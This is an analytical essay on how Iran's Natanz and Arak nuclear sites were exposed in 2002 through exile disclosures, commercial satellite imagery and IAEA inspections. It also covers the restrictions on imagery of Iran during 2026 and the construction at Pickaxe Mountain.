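Hersh also misreported the disclosure itself, writing that the MEK had accurately revealed in 2002 that Iran had begun enriching uranium at a secret underground site. The group had not said that enrichment had begun, and the underground plant was still under construction. His article was mainly about the secret training that US special forces gave MEK members in Nevada from 2005, as Democracy Now! reported. Hersh wrote that the group's ties with Western intelligence deepened after the fall of Saddam Hussein's government in 2003, so those ties are poor evidence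 of how it got its information the year before.

Israel did have a motive, since it regarded Iran's program as a serious threat and an exile group could publicize the site without revealing an Israeli source. But the Mossad would presumably have wanted the world to know that Natanz was for enrichment, so the group's vagueness also counts against this account.

The most likely explanation may be that a foreign official told the NCRI where to look and its contacts in Iran then collected the names and local stories. Rowhani's description of visits and telephone calls fits this explanation as well as it fits the group's own account. The public record rules out neither, and Lewis dismisses the NCRI's role more confidently than his evidence supports. He makes a good case that the group was not the first to know, but a much weaker one that it had no sources of its own.

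### What each account implies about discovery

According to the NCRI, people on the ground discovered Natanz and satellites played no part. In the Israeli account, it is unclear how the site was discovered, because Hersh did not say whether the Mossad had learned of it from an agent, an intercepted message or an image.

Of the three accounts, only Hibbs's gives overhead imagery a definite role. His sources said that images contributed to the suspicion, but they did not say how it began. An analyst could have noticed a large excavation in the desert, and colleagues could then have connected it to Iran's purchases. Analysts could also have started with evidence that Iran was buying centrifuge technology and then looked for a plant. Or one of the spies Rowhani mentioned could have reported the location, and analysts could have used satellite images only to check it.

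The wording that Lewis quotes does not settle the matter, because it describes what the suspicion rested on by December 2002, and evidence that started an investigation can easily become a minor part of the final case. The wording mentions images first and describes procurement information as support, which might suggest that the images mattered more, but the word "hardening" also implies that some suspicion already existed.

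If Jafarzadeh was right that construction began in about 2000, work had been under way for more than a year before the period Hibbs described. During that time, American analysts may have missed the site, seen it without understanding what it was, or watched it all along with a weaker suspicion. To tell which, historians would need the dated reports in which analysts first mentioned Natanz and the reasons the images were taken.

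Even if an image did come first, the analyst who noticed it had strong reasons to examine any large, unexplained construction in Iran, because the United States had suspected the country for years. Finding the site would still be a discovery, since nobody had pointed to it, but it would be weak evidence of the chances of finding a secret plant in a country that no one suspected.

The IAEA used satellite images to verify a claim. Its staff in Vienna began with coordinates from the United States and compared them with commercial photographs. If Hibbs's dates are right, they could have started before the NCRI's press conference, whereas the Institute acquired its own images only afterward.

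## How analysts found the sites in image archives and read the pictures

David Albright, the Institute's president, and his colleague Corey Hinderstein searched DigitalGlobe's archive for both sites using the NCRI's directions. They bought pictures and published them with a short assessment on 12 December 2002, 120 days after the press conference.

The analysts already had reason to expect an enrichment plant somewhere in Iran. They bought the images as part of a longer project on the country's nuclear infrastructure. Albright and Hinderstein wrote that a few years earlier, a senior Iranian official had told the Institute that Iran was pursuing a complete fuel cycle, which includes the steps for making reactor fuel from uranium ore.

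### How far the directions narrowed the search

For Natanz, Jafarzadeh had named a road and a village and placed the site about 40 kilometers southeast of Kashan. Albright and Hinderstein later called the group's geographical information "crude". If the site could lie up to 5 kilometers in either direction along the road from the reported location, and up to 3 kilometers to either side of the road, an analyst would have to search a strip 10 kilometers long and 6 kilometers wide. That is 60 square kilometers, or about one part in 27,500 of Iran's area.

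One QuickBird scene was about 16.5 kilometers wide and covered some 270 square kilometers. The strip is less than 12 kilometers on the diagonal, so it would fit inside a single scene whichever way the road ran. Covering the whole country would take about 6,000 scenes, even with no overlap. At DigitalGlobe's list price, 60 square kilometers of archive imagery cost $1,350.

These allowances for error are assumptions, but the conclusion doesn't depend much on them. Doubling both gives 240 square kilometers, which might require a second scene. If the NCRI had given only the distance and direction from Kashan, an analyst who allowed for 5 kilometers of error in the distance and 22.5 degrees either side of southeast would have had to search about 310 square kilometers. The distance and direction therefore narrowed the search the most, and the road and village reduced the area by another factor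 of five.

The difference in labor is just as large. At QuickBird's full resolution, 60 square kilometers fills about 120 computer screens of 1,280 by 1,024 pixels. At ten seconds a screen, one person could search them in about 20 minutes. The whole of Iran would fill about 3.4 million screens and take that person more than four and a half working years. An analyst could search faster by zooming out, because the largest halls at Natanz were about 300 pixels long and would still be visible. But the analyst would then have to investigate every other large building site in the country.

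The directions to the Arak site, three miles along the highway between Arak and Khondab, were easier to misread. The American Surveyor puts the complex about 30 miles from Arak, so anyone who measured from Arak would have searched the wrong stretch of road. Jafarzadeh presumably meant three miles from Khondab. His remark that the plant was close to the Qara-Chai river would have helped an analyst correct the mistake.

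### The images and their dates

Private buyers could eventually get at least seven images of the two sites, taken before and after the disclosure. The date of DigitalGlobe's Arak image is the least certain. In CNN's *Is Iran Getting Ready to Build Nuclear Weapons?* (2002), the host said the Institute's pictures of both sites were taken in mid-September, and her guest, Hinderstein, did not correct her.

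| Site | Date of image | Satellite or seller | Time from press conference | State of the site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arak | 18 August 2001 | IKONOS | 361 days before | An earlier stage of the heavy water plant |
| Arak | Probably mid-September 2002 | DigitalGlobe | About a month after | Plant under construction |
| Natanz | 16 September 2002 | DigitalGlobe | 33 days after | Thick hall walls visible, smaller building still open |
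| Natanz | 20 September 2002 | IKONOS | 37 days after | Halls partly buried |
| Natanz | 7 February 2003 | DigitalGlobe | 177 days after | Roofs of the large halls unfinished |
| Natanz | 29 February 2004 | IKONOS | 564 days after | Halls completely buried |
| Arak | 29 February 2004 | IKONOS | 564 days after | Complex enlarged, new area prepared |

The Institute for Science and International Security's March 2003 report on Natanz once dates its second image 7 February 2002. This must be a misprint, because elsewhere the report describes progress "between September 2002 and February 2003". The smaller underground building was also open in the September image but had a roof in the February one, so the February image must have been taken later. The misprint matters because an image from February 2002 would have shown the site six months before the NCRI named it.

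All the Natanz images in the table were taken after the press conference, so none shows that a private analyst could have discovered the site beforehand. Satellites from two competing companies photographed the site within four days of each other that September. Customers may have ordered the pictures because of the NCRI's announcement, or the companies may have taken them on their own initiative. Albright and Hinderstein did not explain why DigitalGlobe already had an image.

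The IKONOS image of Arak from August 2001 is better evidence that someone could have found a site without the NCRI, because it shows that construction was already visible from space. But an analyst might not have recognized the site as a heavy water plant, and the customer who ordered the image may already have had a tip about Arak. A fair test would be to mix the image with hundreds of others of Iranian industrial sites and ask analysts who had never heard of Arak to pick out anything suspicious.

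The Institute for Science and International Security later used archive images to work out when Iran had started building another secret enrichment plant, in tunnels near Qom, which became public in 2009. The site looked much the same in images from 2004, 2005 and January 2006, but by June 2007 large amounts of construction material lay beside the two tunnel entrances. The Institute concluded that work on the enrichment plant had begun between January 2006 and June 2007. The earlier images showed the tunnels, but Iran had many tunnel facilities, and nothing in those images indicated that this one would become an enrichment plant.

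### Reading the Natanz site

The December 2002 assessment gave almost no measurements. Albright and Hinderstein provided them in March 2003, after comparing the September and February images and after IAEA officials had visited the site. Their second report therefore mixes what they saw in the images with what they learned from other people.

The largest features were two underground halls, each about 190 by 170 meters, or some 32,000 square meters. A third structure of about 7,700 square meters stood next to both and would provide services to them. An analyst can measure a rectangle of this size well at QuickBird's resolution, because an error of one or two pixels at each edge is only about a meter. The NCRI had given 2.5 hectares for each hall, about a fifth less than the measured area. Wall thickness can't explain the difference, since subtracting 2.5 meters on every side still leaves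 more than 3 hectares. The group may have had a figure for usable floor space, or just a rough estimate.

The September image also showed that the halls had very thick walls. A wall 2 meters thick is only about three pixels wide in such an image, enough to distinguish it from an ordinary wall but not to measure it precisely. Albright and Hinderstein took the thickness from press reports citing US government sources, who put it at more than 2 meters.

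A road ran down into the excavation, and by February most of the road was underground. The shape of the entrance tunnel appeared to protect the plant from a direct hit by a bomb or glide bomb. Albright and Hinderstein took this as further evidence that Iran had put the halls underground to survive an air attack. They also thought that trucks would deliver uranium hexafluoride through the tunnel from the conversion plant at Isfahan.

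The roofs of the two large halls were still incomplete in February. Cranes, cement trucks and dump trucks were at work on them, and many pipes had yet to be installed. Parts of the roofs rose above ground level, and the Institute could not tell whether Iran would build something on top or cover them with soil. In the same area, the September image showed several smaller underground structures. Albright and Hinderstein could not identify them, but noted that a large enrichment plant would need space for storage, ventilation, electricity and water.

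Six large buildings with white roofs stood above ground inside a separate security fence. Their roofs had no skylights, exhausts or exits, except at the entrance areas. Each building had an entrance in a bulge at its side, two looked identical, and each pair had its own air-conditioning system. These features suit centrifuge assembly, which requires clean rooms at a steady temperature because the machines spin so fast, but they would also suit an electronics factory.

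The Institute correctly identified the six buildings as an assembly complex with a pilot enrichment plant. But IAEA officials had already seen centrifuges there, so this part of the March report does not show what an analyst could have worked out from the images alone. Albright and Hinderstein assigned no function to many smaller buildings, although these were just as visible.

### Why they rejected fuel fabrication

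Albright and Hinderstein had rejected fuel fabrication as the site's purpose in December, before any inspector reached Natanz. They cited the satellite image "and other sources" but did not explain their reasoning.

The buildings alone are a reasonable argument against fuel fabrication. A plant making fuel for six large power reactors would handle roughly 120 tonnes of uranium a year, which as oxide would fill a cube less than 2.5 meters on each side. Pressing it into pellets and loading it into rods takes much more room than that, but probably not two halls of 32,000 square meters each. Iran would also have had less reason to protect a fuel fabrication plant from bombs, because it would be easier to rebuild than an enrichment plant.

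The Institute judged from "the nature of the buildings" that the plant would use centrifuges rather than another enrichment method. The main industrial alternative was gaseous diffusion, in which pumps force uranium hexafluoride through thousands of porous barriers. Diffusion uses tens of times as much electricity as centrifuges for the same amount of enrichment, and almost all of that energy becomes heat. A large diffusion plant would therefore need a major power supply and extensive cooling equipment, and the Institute described neither at Natanz. Wide halls with few openings fit centrifuges better, since operators can install the machines in long identical rows and each one uses little power.

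But this argument works only if one already believes that the site is nuclear. Large underground halls with thick walls could also hold missiles, ammunition or a military headquarters. The NCRI's claim that the site was nuclear made these uses less likely and left Albright and Hinderstein with a short list of fuel cycle plants to compare.

Confidential sources may have made the identification even easier. Albright and Hinderstein credited their overall findings to the Institute's own assessments and "confidential sources". If Hibbs was right, American analysts had by then suspected an enrichment plant at Natanz for about a year. US officials were also talking to the press that week, and CNN cited them for the claim about two potential nuclear facilities. If one of these officials had already told Albright that Natanz was for enrichment, the Institute was using the image to check an intelligence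 finding rather than reaching its conclusion independently.

The December paper's wording suggests the outside help mattered more for Natanz than for Arak. Albright and Hinderstein wrote that they had "confirmed through photo interpretation" that Arak appeared to be a heavy water plant. For Natanz they cited the picture and other sources, and wrote only that it "possibly" had an enrichment plant. Hinderstein sounded a little more confident on television the next day, when she said the site appeared to be an enrichment plant, "possibly centrifuges".

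Lewis (2007) credits Hinderstein as the first to publicly identify Natanz as a centrifuge plant. This mattered even if officials had secretly reached the same view, because journalists and other governments could now discuss the site's real purpose. But the public record does not show how confident she and Albright would have been from the image alone.

### Reading the Arak site

Arak was easier to identify because much of a heavy water plant's equipment stands outdoors. In ordinary water, only about one hydrogen atom in 6,400 is deuterium, so a plant has to process a huge amount of water to collect a useful quantity. Many large plants pass water and hydrogen sulfide gas through tall towers, where deuterium moves between the two. Trays inside the towers bring the liquid and gas into contact. This design matches the NCRI's description of towers with 70 perforated trays each.

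From directly above, a tower looks like a small circle with a long shadow. With the sun 50 degrees above the horizon, one of the 48-meter towers the NCRI described would cast a shadow about 40 meters long, or roughly 66 QuickBird pixels. The tower, 3 meters across, would be about five pixels wide. The Institute directed readers to satellite and ground-level pictures of heavy water plants in other countries to compare the layouts.

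Oil refineries and fertilizer plants also have tall towers, so the NCRI's tip probably helped here too. The group had named the correct type of plant, so Albright and Hinderstein only needed to check whether the picture fit, whereas at Natanz they had to find a better explanation than the group's.

Analysts had failed to find a reactor that would use the heavy water, probably because Iran had not begun to build one. The research group GlobalSecurity.org compared the IKONOS images from August 2001 and February 2004 and found that the complex had grown beyond the heavy water plant. The group identified one newly prepared area as a possible site for the reactor, according to The American Surveyor.

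### Estimating what Natanz could produce

In March 2003 the Institute used the size of the halls to estimate how much enrichment Natanz could perform. The two large halls had a combined footprint of a little over 60,000 square meters. Albright and Hinderstein assumed that each centrifuge would need roughly one square meter and estimated that the halls could hold about 50,000. They then assumed that each machine would perform up to 5 SWU a year:

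50,000 centrifuges × 5 SWU per year = 250,000 SWU per year

They called the result a rough estimate with extensive uncertainties. Only the area came from the images, and it is a gross figure that includes walls, corridors and equipment rooms and covers only one level. Iran could have fitted substantially more machines into the halls by packing them tightly or stacking them.

The estimate of 50,000 machines was close to Iran's plan for the finished plant, which it told the IAEA would contain over 50,000 centrifuges. But the match doesn't necessarily show that the image analysis was accurate, because one machine per square meter would have given 60,000 or slightly more. The Institute may have subtracted space for other uses, or it may have heard Iran's figure from someone who had talked to the inspectors.

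The assumed output was much less accurate. Iran's first production model, the IR-1, has performed closer to 1 SWU a year than 5. Satellite images can't show this, because output depends mainly on the rotor's length and speed. Albright and Hinderstein had written "up to 5", so their figure was a ceiling, but the total of 250,000 SWU was about five times too high for the machines Iran installed.

The table below shows how much this matters. Iran said it wanted nuclear power plants with a total capacity of 6,000 megawatts, which the Institute calculated would need 600,000 SWU a year. The Institute also estimated that 10,000 SWU would produce enough highly enriched uranium for three weapons. The 5,000-machine case comes from press reports at the time, and the Institute thought that number might be an interim goal.

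| Centrifuges | Output of each per year | Plant output per year | Share of need for 6,000 megawatts | Time to perform 10,000 SWU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 5 SWU | 250,000 SWU | 42% | 15 days |
| 50,000 | 2 SWU | 100,000 SWU | 17% | 5 weeks |
| 50,000 | 1 SWU | 50,000 SWU | 8% | 10 weeks |
| 5,000 | 1 SWU | 5,000 SWU | Less than 1% | 2 years |

With 50,000 machines, the plant could quickly do enough enrichment for several bombs at any of these outputs. The estimate was therefore good enough to show that Natanz could support a weapons program, but it did not reliably show whether the plant made sense as a source of reactor fuel. At 250,000 SWU a year, the plant could have supplied two and a half large reactors, but at 50,000 SWU it would have supplied only half of one. Albright and Hinderstein thought the plant's large capacity supported Iran's claim that it was for fuel, but the lower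 figure weakens this argument.

The number of weapons is also uncertain. 10,000 SWU can produce roughly 52 kilograms of uranium enriched to 90 percent, which is enough for three weapons if each uses about 17 kilograms. Under the IAEA's planning figure of 25 kilograms of uranium-235 per weapon, the same material would be enough for just under two. A plant that left 0.5 percent uranium-235 in its waste, instead of 0.3 percent, would use more natural uranium but could produce about 65 kilograms with the same 10,000 SWU.

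Albright and Hinderstein also warned that Iran might build a much smaller plant elsewhere solely for weapons. At one square meter per machine, a 10,000-SWU plant would need about 2,000 square meters of centrifuge floor if each machine performed 5 SWU, or 10,000 square meters if each performed 1 SWU. Even the larger floor would be less than a sixth of the area of the two Natanz halls and would fit in a building 100 meters on each side. Natanz was conspicuous largely because Iran had designed it on the scale of a fuel plant.

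### Before Iran covered the halls

The timing of the September 2002 images was fortunate. Lewis explains on the website of NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear security, that Iran built the Natanz halls in an open pit and then covered them with earth. A suitable image can show such a structure only until workers finish covering it.

An analyst can learn different things at each stage of construction. A bare pit shows only that someone is digging. Once the walls are up, the analyst can see their outline and thickness and, until the roof goes on, how the interior is divided. The September images show this stage. By February 2003, the roof of the smaller building hid almost all of the interior structure visible in the earlier picture.

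Iran finished covering the halls between 7 February 2003 and 29 February 2004. In the later IKONOS image, GlobalSecurity.org could see only a small tunnel entrance where the halls had been visible, and it described layers of soil and reinforced concrete above them. If Jafarzadeh was right that construction began in about 2000, the site was open to view from above for roughly three to four years, though the walls were probably visible for only part of that time.

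The depth of the halls is harder to establish because an ordinary overhead picture does not show how much soil lies on a roof. Analysts can estimate the soil's thickness if they have accurate ground heights from before and after the work, but the Institute's March report gives no depth. The NCRI put the halls about 8 meters underground in December 2002, before Iran had finished the cover.

Someone who first looked at Natanz in 2004 would have seen a fenced compound, some surface buildings and a large area of disturbed ground. That might have suggested an underground facility, but it would not have revealed the size of the halls or the thickness of their walls. Image archives partly solve this problem, because an analyst in 2004 could still have bought images taken in September 2002, before the halls were buried.

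### Limits on images of Iran in 2025 and 2026

Private analysts still had access to images of Iran in June 2025, when Israel and then the United States attacked its nuclear sites. Lewis and his team used satellite images to assess the damage, and their findings contradicted some of the Trump administration's statements, according to Fillmore, writing for the Middlebury Institute.

Access to satellite images became much more restricted after the United States and Israel began an air campaign against Iran at the end of February 2026. The main supplier was Planet Labs, a California company whose satellites can photograph most of the world's land every day. Columbia Journalism Review's *Blind Spots* (2026) describes the restrictions of March and April. The first reports that Planet had reopened access to its images of Iran, including LB.ua's *BBC* (2026), appeared in early July. The November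 entry comes from Militarnyi's *U.S. Pressures Satellite Companies to Restrict Access to Middle East Imagery* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Planet's policy |
|---|---|
| 6 March | Four-day delay for new images of the Gulf states, Iraq and nearby conflict zones |
| 11 March | Two-week delay, now covering all of Iran |
| 4 April | Indefinite hold on images taken since about 9 March |
| Early July | Access to images of Iran restored, limits kept for Israel, Lebanon, Iraq and Gaza |
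| November | Access to the wider Middle East only partly restored |

Planet described the March delays as its own decision, but in April it told customers that the US government had asked all satellite image providers to withhold pictures of the conflict area, as Shakil (2026) reported for Reuters. The government asked companies to comply voluntarily and did not formally use its shutter control power. But Militarnyi notes that such requests carry a lot of weight because the government is the companies' largest customer.

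Vantor, DigitalGlobe's corporate successor, introduced its own controls and said no government had required them. According to The Spokesman-Review's *Satellite companies restrict access to Middle East imagery amid Iran war*, the company said it could limit who ordered new images or bought historical ones. The limit on historical images would matter most in a case like Natanz, because the Institute depended on buying a picture DigitalGlobe had already taken.

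Officials and members of Congress worried that Iran would use commercial images to target American forces. Sam Lair, a researcher at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, told Columbia Journalism Review that a two-week delay would solve that problem. He was not sure an indefinite hold was justified, and he suspected that the government wanted to avoid embarrassing revelations about the war.

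A gap of several months hinders the study of a building site far more than a two-week delay. Almost four months passed between 9 March and the first reports that Planet had restored access. At Natanz, images taken less than five months apart show the smaller building first open and then roofed. During a similar hold, Iran could finish the most revealing stage of construction before outsiders saw it. They could still study that stage later if the company had kept taking pictures and eventually released them.

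Planet did release its pictures of Iran, roughly 250,000 of them according to Israel National News' *Satellite photos show scope of damage to Iran*, which reported that they showed damage at nearly 800 military sites. CNN and the Institute then examined images from June and July, according to РБК-Україна's *Іран почав відновлювати "ядерку" згідно із супутниковими знимками*. They saw Iran putting temporary covers over holes left by the strikes, and concrete mixers appeared some weeks later. The sites included Parchin, near Tehran, and Pickaxe Mountain, a tunnel complex close to Natanz.

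During the hold, some journalists still bought new high-resolution images from the French company Airbus for a few hundred dollars each, and others used free but less detailed images from European satellites. Kevin O'Connell, a former director of the US Office of Space Commerce, said that when American firms stopped supplying images of certain places, competitors, including Chinese companies, quickly offered them. But in November, *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes* (Abdel-Ghani, 2026) summarized a video in which the *New York Times* warned that the limits were making it harder to monitor Iran's nuclear program. By then the House Intelligence Committee had asked the Pentagon and the director of national intelligence for a new plan to regulate satellite companies that work for the government.

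## What inspectors found and what the images could not show

CNN broadcast the Institute's images of Natanz and Arak on 12 December 2002. The next day State Department spokesman Richard Boucher described the Natanz image to reporters. According to VOA's *State Department* (2002), he said parts of the site were below ground and that Iran was already covering some of them with earth. He accused Iran of "constructing a secret underground site" where it could make material for bombs.

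Boucher also said that the United States had known about the two sites for some months. In August another spokesman had declined to comment on them. Boucher could probably speak openly because the commercial images let him describe Natanz without revealing anything from American spies or satellites.

He inferred from the plant's burial that Iran had probably never meant to declare it as part of a peaceful program. The images could not show this, because a government might also bury a plant it planned to declare, to protect it from an air attack. Iranian officials later said they had put part of the site underground for safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. Team Views Site of a Nuclear Plant in Iran*.

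Iran's government spokesman, Abdollah Ramazanzadeh, replied on 13 December 2002 that Iran had no hidden atomic activities and that all its nuclear work was non-military. On 9 February 2003 President Mohammad Khatami announced on television that Iran had mined uranium and prepared processing plants at Isfahan and Kashan. The Acronym Institute's *US Alleges Clandestine Nuclear Activity in Iran* (2003) quotes both statements. The Institute for Science and International Security (2003) took Khatami's announcement as an acknowledgment of the enrichment plant at Natanz, which is near Kashan.

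The next day Gholamreza Aghazadeh, the head of Iran's atomic energy organization, said that the conversion plant at Isfahan would make uranium oxide, uranium hexafluoride and uranium metal. No image of Natanz or Arak could have revealed the plans for oxide or metal. Natural uranium oxide can fuel a heavy water reactor, so his remarks suggested a use for the plant at Arak. The metal was more worrying because it has few civil uses and is a key ingredient of nuclear weapons.

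### Inside the pilot plant

ElBaradei visited Natanz on 21 February with the head of the IAEA's safeguards department and another senior safeguards official. He described a pilot plant "nearly ready for operation" and a much larger plant still under construction (*Statement by Director General Mohamed ElBaradei to the Board of Governors (Excerpts)*, 2003).

The Institute for Science and International Security reported in March that the visitors had seen about 160 centrifuges operating in a cascade without uranium, and components for another 1,000. A State Department official told the Arms Control Association (2003) that the number operating was about 164, which is plausible because Iran later showed the IAEA a design for a cascade of 164 machines.

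Whether the centrifuges were "operating" is less certain. The IAEA wrote only that Aghazadeh had told the visitors about "over 100" installed casings, the outer shells in which the rotors spin. Iran first put uranium into a single centrifuge at the plant on 25 June 2003 and began testing a ten-machine cascade on 19 August. The IAEA reported that workers were still finishing the 164-machine cascade in October. The visitors in February may have seen machines spinning without uranium, but they probably did not see a finished cascade.

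The State Department official said the spare parts were for the larger plant. But most of them may have been for the pilot plant, because Iran planned to finish installing about 1,000 machines there by the end of 2003.

The Institute's second image of Natanz, taken two weeks before the visit, showed the pilot plant's roof. The building would have looked the same from above whether it held 160 centrifuges, 1,000 or none. The huge unfinished halls stood out most in the images, but Iran's most advanced work was in the much plainer pilot plant nearby. This helps explain why ElBaradei, according to the Arms Control Association, found during the visit that Natanz was more advanced than his agency had realized.

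### The missing uranium

The visit established what Natanz was for, but not what Iran had done before building it. Iran said that it had begun its centrifuge program in 1997, had relied on published information and computer simulations, and had never put uranium into a centrifuge. The Carnegie Endowment (2003) reported that experts doubted this, because a country would be unlikely to start producing centrifuges in series without testing them on uranium. The Arms Control Association noted that secret tests with uranium would have violated Iran's safeguards agreement.

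During the February visit, Iran acknowledged that it had imported about 1.8 tonnes of natural uranium in 1991 without reporting it. The supplier had recently confirmed the sale after repeated questions from the IAEA. More than half of the shipment was uranium hexafluoride, which Iran could have used to test centrifuges. Inspectors found the first physical clue in March, when one of the hexafluoride cylinders weighed less than Iran had declared. Iran said that 1.9 kilograms had leaked through faulty valves.

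In its June 2003 report, the IAEA said the quantities of undeclared uranium were not large, but called the number of Iran's reporting failures "a matter of concern". It also said Iran had converted most of another imported compound into uranium metal, which none of Iran's existing or planned reactors needed. The IAEA had not yet determined whether Iran had tested centrifuges with uranium, and it wanted to take samples at Kala Electric's workshop in Tehran.

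### What the samples contained

Inspectors typically take an environmental sample by wiping a surface with a cloth, which a laboratory then checks for uranium particles too small to see. Each particle keeps the isotope mix of the material it came from. A particle with far more than 0.7 percent uranium-235 must have come from enriched material, even if someone has since removed the equipment and cleaned the room. The isotope mix alone does not show which country enriched the material.

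Inspectors took their first samples at the Natanz pilot plant between March and June 2003, before Iran put uranium into the centrifuges there. The samples contained highly enriched uranium, which has at least 20 percent uranium-235, although Iran had declared no such material. The IAEA gave Iran the results on 11 June. Iran said the uranium came from contaminated centrifuge parts it had bought abroad. This was possible, but it contradicted Iran's earlier claim that it had developed the program itself.

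Later samples contained a second type of highly enriched uranium, and the IAEA found differences between the casings. Its centrifuge experts recognized the machines as an early European design and judged that Iran could not have reached this level without testing with uranium hexafluoride. In August Iranian officials said that Iran had decided to start the program in 1985, twelve years earlier than they had previously claimed, and had received centrifuge drawings through a foreign intermediary around 1987.

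Kala Electric was harder to check. In March Iran refused to open one building at the workshop, saying no keys were available. It did not allow sampling until August, when inspectors noticed that workers had modified the premises considerably. The samples still contained particles of both low-enriched and highly enriched uranium.

On 21 October 2003 Iran admitted that it had tested centrifuges at Kala Electric with uranium hexafluoride. The tests had used the missing 1.9 kilograms, so the story about leaking valves was false. Iran said the tests ran from 1999 to 2002 and reached an enrichment of 1.2 percent. In early October it had told inspectors that it had scrapped the workshop's centrifuges, but at the end of the month it showed them the machines.

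A satellite could not have detected this evidence. The missing uranium hexafluoride contained only about 1.3 kilograms of uranium, and the workshop was an ordinary building in a large city.

The samples did not prove that Iran had made highly enriched uranium. In November 2003 the IAEA was still investigating the source of the particles, and it had so far found no evidence that the undeclared work was part of a weapons program. In 2005 it judged that the evidence, on balance, supported Iran's explanation that most of the highly enriched particles came from parts bought abroad. The particles were still useful to inspectors, because Iran could explain them only by admitting to those purchases. Inspectors could then ask who had supplied the parts and how Iran had used them.

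The table compares what each source of information established about Natanz and the centrifuge program behind it.

| Question | NCRI's claims | Satellite images | February 2003 visit | Environmental samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did the site exist? | First public claim | Confirmed a large building site | Confirmed | Nothing new |
| Where was it? | Road, village and distance | Exact position and layout | Nothing new | Nothing new |
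| What was it for? | Nuclear work, but no mention of enrichment in 2002 | Probable enrichment plant, with help from other sources | Two centrifuge plants, declared by Iran | Enriched particles on the equipment |
| How far along was it? | Buildings three months from completion, which was wrong for the main plant | Walls and roofs on two dates | Over 100 casings in the pilot plant | Nothing |
| Had Iran done undeclared work? | Named Kala Electric as a test site in February 2003 | Nothing | Iran admitted the 1991 imports but denied any tests with uranium | Traces that Iran's declarations did not explain |

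The images were most useful for locating the site and following its construction. For the last question, the NCRI's second disclosure was more useful than any image because it helped direct inspectors to a workshop where they could take samples.

### Did publication force Iran's hand?

Aghazadeh agreed to an IAEA visit in September 2002, before the Institute published its images, when ElBaradei asked him about both sites during the agency's annual conference. The two sides first scheduled the visit for October and later for December. Iran then asked for another delay, and the Arms Control Association reported that, just before the Institute published the images, the IAEA moved the visit to February. Publication therefore did not prompt Iran's invitation or the choice of month.

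The IAEA also knew what Natanz was without being told by the Institute for Science and International Security. In February 2003 the Institute wrote that the agency had worked out the purpose of both sites the previous autumn, using commercial images and information from member states.

The NCRI's press conference is more likely to have led to the inspectors' access. ElBaradei asked Aghazadeh about sites that the media had reported in August. Even if the United States had already given the IAEA coordinates, as Hibbs reported, ElBaradei could now raise the subject without mentioning a secret briefing. He told the board in March 2003 that the information had reached the IAEA "last September", and the Institute wrote that the agency had not known of Natanz before the NCRI spoke. Both statements count against Hibbs's account, although ElBaradei may have been protecting a source or thinking of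 what Aghazadeh told him at the IAEA's September conference.

The images may have discouraged Iran from postponing the visit a third time. Iran had no legal duty to admit the visitors, but after the December publicity another delay would have looked like an admission of guilt. This is plausible, but no public evidence shows that Iranian leaders reasoned this way.

Khatami's speech is another possible effect of the Institute's pictures. He gave it 59 days after the broadcast, but only 12 days before ElBaradei reached Natanz. He would have had good reason to announce the program before the inspectors did, even if the Institute had published nothing.

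Iran's later concessions are easier to connect with other events:

| Date | Iran's concession | What came before it |
|---|---|---|
| September 2002 | Agreed to a visit | The NCRI's press conference and ElBaradei's questions |
| 9 February 2003 | Described its fuel program on television | The images, and a visit 12 days away |
| 21–26 February 2003 | Declared both Natanz plants and accepted the early-notice rule | ElBaradei's visit |
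| August 2003 | Allowed sampling at Kala Electric | Enriched particles at Natanz and an appeal from the IAEA's board |
| 21 October 2003 | Admitted testing centrifuges with uranium | Enriched particles at Kala Electric and a board deadline at the end of October |
| 10 November 2003 | Suspended enrichment work | The board's demand in September and an agreement with France, Germany and Britain |

The images had a clearer effect on publicity than on access, but the publicity did not persuade Russia to stop building the Bushehr reactor. Boucher used the images to argue that it should. Alexander Rumyantsev, the Russian atomic energy minister, answered on 15 December that there was no proof of a violation, according to the Acronym Institute. Ten days later, he agreed in Tehran to speed up the work.

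Gerami and Goldschmidt credit the public revelations of 2002 with setting off one of the most intensive inspections in the IAEA's history. This is reasonable for the revelations as a whole, but the NCRI's announcement deserves most of the credit because ElBaradei had secured his invitation before the images appeared.

### Images without inspection

Israeli and American attacks in June 2025 destroyed or badly damaged Natanz's enrichment plants, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The United States has attacked the site again since February 2026, Cook reported in *Images show mystery site near Pickaxe Mountain as Trump makes Iran threat* (2026). Inspectors have not returned to Natanz, where the Institute has identified an apparently intact, partly underground structure that it thinks Iran intended for large-scale enrichment,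 according to Gulf News' *Satellite images show surge in construction at Iran’s deeply buried Pickaxe Mountain* (2026).

Since about 2020 Iran has also been digging tunnels into a granite mountain, known in English as Pickaxe Mountain, about two kilometers south of Natanz. Analysts have far more images of this complex than the Institute had of Natanz in 2002. But Iran has not let the IAEA inside, so the complex shows how much analysts can learn from repeated images without an inspection.

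Bermudez (2026), in *New Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals an Uptick in 2026 Construction Activity*, found more building work at Pickaxe Mountain in 2026 than at any earlier point in the site's history. His study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research group, covered six years of images. NDTV's *"Surge In Construction" Seen At Iran's Suspected Nuke Site At Pickaxe Mountain* (2026) reports that the study also found that Iran had put up a security perimeter, paved the roads inside it and strengthened the tunnel entrances. The CSIS analysts thought that Iran had moved from digging to probable construction inside the mountain.

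Analysts can also follow smaller changes. The Institute compared images from 1 and 22 April 2026 and saw that grey earth had partly blocked the two eastern entrances, according to Iran International's *Iran tells vessels Strait of Hormuz ports ready to provide maritime services* (2026). The earth would slow vehicles, and the Institute read it as a possible defensive measure.

The purpose of the complex is much less clear. CSIS considered three possibilities:

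- **Centrifuge assembly:** In 2020 Ali Akbar Salehi, then head of Iran's nuclear program, announced an underground assembly plant near Natanz.
- **Enrichment:** Iran could use the tunnels to enrich its stock of about 440 kilograms of 60 percent uranium to weapons grade.
- **Weapons-related work:** Iran could replace the uranium metal and chemical conversion plants that it lost at Isfahan in June 2025.

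These uses have very different implications, but all of them would require strong entrances, good roads and a fence. CSIS did not think the site was operating as an enrichment plant, because the images did not show some of the activity that analysts would expect, but this does not mean the tunnels are empty. Israeli intelligence reportedly believes that Iran moved centrifuges and parts into the mountain in the fall of 2025. A truck carrying centrifuges can look the same in satellite images as one carrying cement, and CSIS could neither confirm nor refute the claim.

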